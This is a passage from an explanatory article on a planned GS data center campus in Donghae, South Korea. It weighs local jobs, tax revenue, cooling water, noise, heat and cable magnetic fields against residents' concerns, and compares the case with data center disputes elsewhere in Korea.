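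배 reports that residents and local specialists will have priority for jobs in operations and building management, though it is unclear whether "local" means Donghae or the whole of Gangwon. Three universities in the province are to run data center courses, with GS staff helping to design the curriculum, teach, mentor students and supervise work placements. The courses matter because priority helps little if residents lack the qualifications. Donghae's four-year university closed in 2018, so young people usually leave to study.

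### Population and tax

Donghae's population has fallen from more than 100,000 in the 1990s to fewer than 90,000, and the city has recently lost about 1,000 residents a year. If newcomers took all 1,000 jobs and each brought one family member, they would make up for about two years of decline. If current residents took the jobs instead, the population would not grow, but fewer young people might leave.

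Donghae has not published a forecast of its tax income from the campus, but the tax rules allow a rough estimate. South Korean cities generally charge 0.25% a year on 70% of a commercial building's assessed value, which is usually well below its construction cost. If officials assessed phase one at 5 trillion won, a third of its cost, the city would receive about 8.8 billion won a year, less than 2% of its annual budget of more than 500 billion won. It could receive less at first, because companies in industrial complexes can often get large tax reductions in their first years.

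The tenants' processors would add nothing to Donghae's property tax revenue, because South Korea's property tax does not cover computers. Virginia's counties do tax them, which is why Loudoun County, the center of the state's data center industry, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year from it. Donghae would not collect most of that kind of revenue.

Other taxes would help somewhat. Gangwon would collect a one-time tax of 2.8% on the cost of the new buildings, up to 420 billion won for phase one before any reductions, and would pass part of it to its cities. The province also collects 0.6 won per kilowatt-hour from coal plants. If the campus led them to generate another 7.4 TWh a year, the tax would bring in 4.4 billion won annually, and Donghae would get a share for the power generated in the city. Ko Young-chan, a Seoul district councilor who lives near a disputed data center,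 claimed the center would bring the district no tax revenue, according to The Korea Times' *'Why not Gangnam?'* (2026). Donghae would receive some, but the yearly income looks modest next to the announced investment.

### The residents' meeting

Residents heard GS's plans on 20 November at the city's lifelong learning center. GS presented measures against noise and electromagnetic fields, along with ideas for using local resources, Newspim reported. Residents asked for firmer terms on local hiring and for environmental checks that consider the size of the whole project.

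The demand about size is reasonable because noise, heat and water use all grow with the load. Checking only the first block would cover about 4% of the planned capacity. National law does not list data centers as a separate category requiring an environmental impact assessment. Developers of large industrial complexes do need one, but residents would learn little about a gigawatt of cooling equipment from an assessment made for factories.

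The meeting came too late to affect the first block, because the city had issued the building permit in October and the groundbreaking was eight days away. Some of the same concerns had already come up on 6 November, at a public lecture that Democratic members of the city council held at a library. According to Newspim, heat from air cooling and low-frequency noise were raised there as effects that still needed checking. The organizers belong to the president's party, so partisan opposition alone does not explain the doubts. On 19 November, the city briefed the council about the campus, and Newspim's headline emphasized measures for residents' safety.

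### Cooling and water

A data center uses air or liquid to carry heat away from its processors, then releases that heat outdoors. GS Caltex's liquid cooling technology deals mainly with the first step. Neighbors are affected mainly by the outdoor release, for which the operator has three main options.

| How heat leaves the site | Fresh water for phase one | Main local effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fans blow air over radiators | Very little after the first filling | Noise, warm air, more electricity use |
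| Water evaporates in cooling towers | About 30 million liters a day | Pressure on water supplies, visible vapor |
| Seawater absorbs it | Very little | Warm discharge, harm to marine life |

The figure for cooling towers assumes 70% load, at which phase one would release about 20 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day. Evaporating one liter of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours, so the towers would evaporate about 30 million liters a day. That is more than all of Donghae's residents use, if they use the South Korean average of around 300 liters of tap water each a day. The towers would also need extra water to flush out the salts that evaporation leaves behind. 손 notes that a Google data center planned in Uruguay met fierce opposition during a severe drought in 2023 because it needed 7.6 million liters a day, about a quarter of what Donghae's towers would evaporate.

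Donghae could not easily supply that amount, because it depends heavily on the Jeoncheon, a short mountain stream, and the Dalbang reservoir. Gangneung, the next city up the coast, ran so short of water in the late summer of 2025 that the national government declared a disaster and the city restricted household supplies. GS could use treated wastewater instead, but cooling towers for phase one would need nearly all the wastewater Donghae's households produce, or more.

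Seawater cooling would avoid the shortage. Carrying away phase one's average heat would take about 29 cubic meters of seawater per second, warmed by 7°C. The pumps would draw in fish eggs and larvae, and many would die. Warm water holds less oxygen, and a steady warm current can drive away cold-water species and damage seaweed, though some fish gather in it in winter. The Bukpyeong coal plant discharges warm water too, so if the campus also made it run more, the fishing grounds would receive extra heat from both. Fishing households would have good reason to ask for a study and compensation before GS chose this method.

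GS has not announced which cooling option it will use, and in July the city was still checking whether it could meet the project's water needs. The lecture's focus on air cooling suggests that local councilors expected the data center to use fans, at least at first. Fans would be the safest option for the city's water supply but also the noisiest.

### Noise and heat

Every 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, so an acoustic weapon at 140 decibels is about 20,000 times as intense as the 97 decibels that an American campaigner quoted by 손 gave for very large data centers. The campaigner said the two levels were not far apart. The thresholds in 손's article are more useful for Donghae. Sound above 85 decibels can damage hearing, and research links levels around 65 decibels to stress and higher blood pressure.

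South Korea generally limits factory noise in residential areas to 45 decibels at night. Sound from a single machine falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so noise from a generator that produced 97 decibels at one meter would fall to 45 at about 400 meters over open ground. A hundred such machines running together would add 20 decibels. Diesel generators normally run only during tests and power cuts, but cooling fans run all night. GS can reduce the noise by using larger, slower fans, building sound barriers and placing the equipment on the side away from homes.

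Low-frequency noise is harder to control. A deep hum passes through walls and windows more easily than a high-pitched sound, and ordinary decibel readings give it little weight because human ears are less sensitive to it. A site could therefore meet the 45-decibel limit and still keep people awake. Measuring low-frequency noise in nearby bedrooms before and after the first block opens would settle most arguments about it.

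Heat is a smaller concern for most residents. Researchers at Cambridge, Nanyang Technological University and elsewhere used satellite data to study more than 6,000 large data centers and found that temperatures around them had risen by 2°C on average, 손 reported. Satellites measure the temperature of the ground and roofs, which can rise just because buildings have replaced fields. That effect would be small on an industrial plot. But at full load, the 700 MW planned at Bukpyeong would release about 2,650 watts of heat per square meter, more than two and a half times the strength of midday summer sunshine. Much of the warm air would rise, and sea winds would disperse some of it, but people in the nearest homes could still notice it on calm nights.

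### The cable and its magnetic field

장 reported that the underground line GS rerouted around Bukpyeong's five-day market will connect the campus to the Bukpyeong substation. A buried cable's metal covering blocks its electric field, but neither the covering nor the soil blocks its magnetic field. Its strength depends on the current and falls quickly with distance.

South Korea limits the public's exposure to magnetic fields to 83.3 microteslas. The Korea Times reported that in September 2025, the science ministry and the Korea Communications Agency took measurements near high-voltage cables at six data centers and found about 1% of the limit at each, or roughly 0.8 microteslas. This is reassuring for small urban sites, but the Donghae cable would carry much more current than the cables at most such sites. The table shows the estimated field one meter above the ground, assuming a 154-kilovolt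 circuit buried 1.5 meters deep, with its three conductors in a triangle, 25 centimeters apart.

| Power in the circuit | Directly above | 10 meters to the side |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 3.7 microteslas, 4% of the limit | 0.2 microteslas |
| 300 MW | 11 microteslas, 13% of the limit | 0.6 microteslas |

Even the highest of these estimates is well within the limit. The dispute is about long-term exposure at lower levels. The World Health Organization's cancer agency puts the magnetic fields from power lines in group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", which also includes traditional Asian pickled vegetables. *전자파 공포가 멈춰 세운 송전탑, 근거는 '2B등급'뿐* (이, 2026) stresses that the classification concerns whether a danger may exist and does not measure its size.

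The classification rests mainly on studies that found about twice the usual rate of childhood leukemia in the few homes where the field averaged more than 0.3 to 0.4 microteslas. The disease is rare, and laboratory research has not established how such weak fields could cause it. A cautious designer can still keep homes below that level, which on the assumptions in the table means placing a 300 MW circuit about 13 meters away. The cable's distance from bedrooms matters more than the detour around the market, because people who live along the new route sleep there every night, while stallholders would have been near the original route one day in five.

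### The joint council

GS says it will keep checking how the campus affects the environment and daily life, but its joint council with the city has no announced power to stop work, order measurements or fine GS for missing a hiring target. The council can embarrass the company, and the city can take the council's views into account when GS applies for more permits.

GS has so far agreed mostly to general terms, and the minimum share of construction jobs for local workers is still not public. Newspim reported that on 19 November, nine days before the groundbreaking, the city was still holding an interim meeting to identify projects it could work on with GS. A stronger agreement would state the minimum hiring share, define who counts as local and let an independent body publish noise readings.

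Independence is important because residents may not trust measurements from the company that wants to build. Speakers at a National Assembly seminar on 9 November argued that trust in the process has to come before field readings, the Electronic Times reported. They wanted a neutral specialist body, rather than KEPCO, to work with residents from the start of site selection. It is too late to do this for Donghae's first block, but not for the parts of the campus that still have no named plot.

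### How other disputes have gone

A council does not guarantee agreement. Asia Business Daily's *Surging Demand for AIDC* reported that the first meeting of a public-private council on an 80 MW data center in Incheon's Michuhol district ended in discord. In Geumcheon, in southwestern Seoul, residents had protested outside the district office for 203 days in a row by 21 September 2026. An eight-story data center was already going up about 100 meters from the entrance to their apartment complex, which has more than 1,700 households, and many were angry that nobody had told them earlier. The district had received about 400 complaints, The Korea Times reported.

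The dispute in Deogi-dong, a neighborhood of Goyang near Seoul, has gone further and involves a developer that GS E&C backs. Residents objected to a data center close to their homes, and in 2024 the city refused to accept the developer's notice that it was starting work. The developer appealed to a provincial commission and won. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Data center construction sparks NIMBY opposition amid Korea's big AI push* reported continuing anger in July 2025, although one person who claimed to live in Deogi-dong welcomed the jobs and said the building was better than a garbage dump.

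Goyang had already issued a building permit, which left it few legal ways to stop the project. Donghae is in the same position with the first 100 MW. The Donghae site is in an industrial complex, so fewer people live next to it than next to the sites in Goyang and Geumcheon, and GS has moved the cable route once. The city's best chance to get firm terms on hiring, noise and water is before it issues permits for the other 1.1 GW of phase one.
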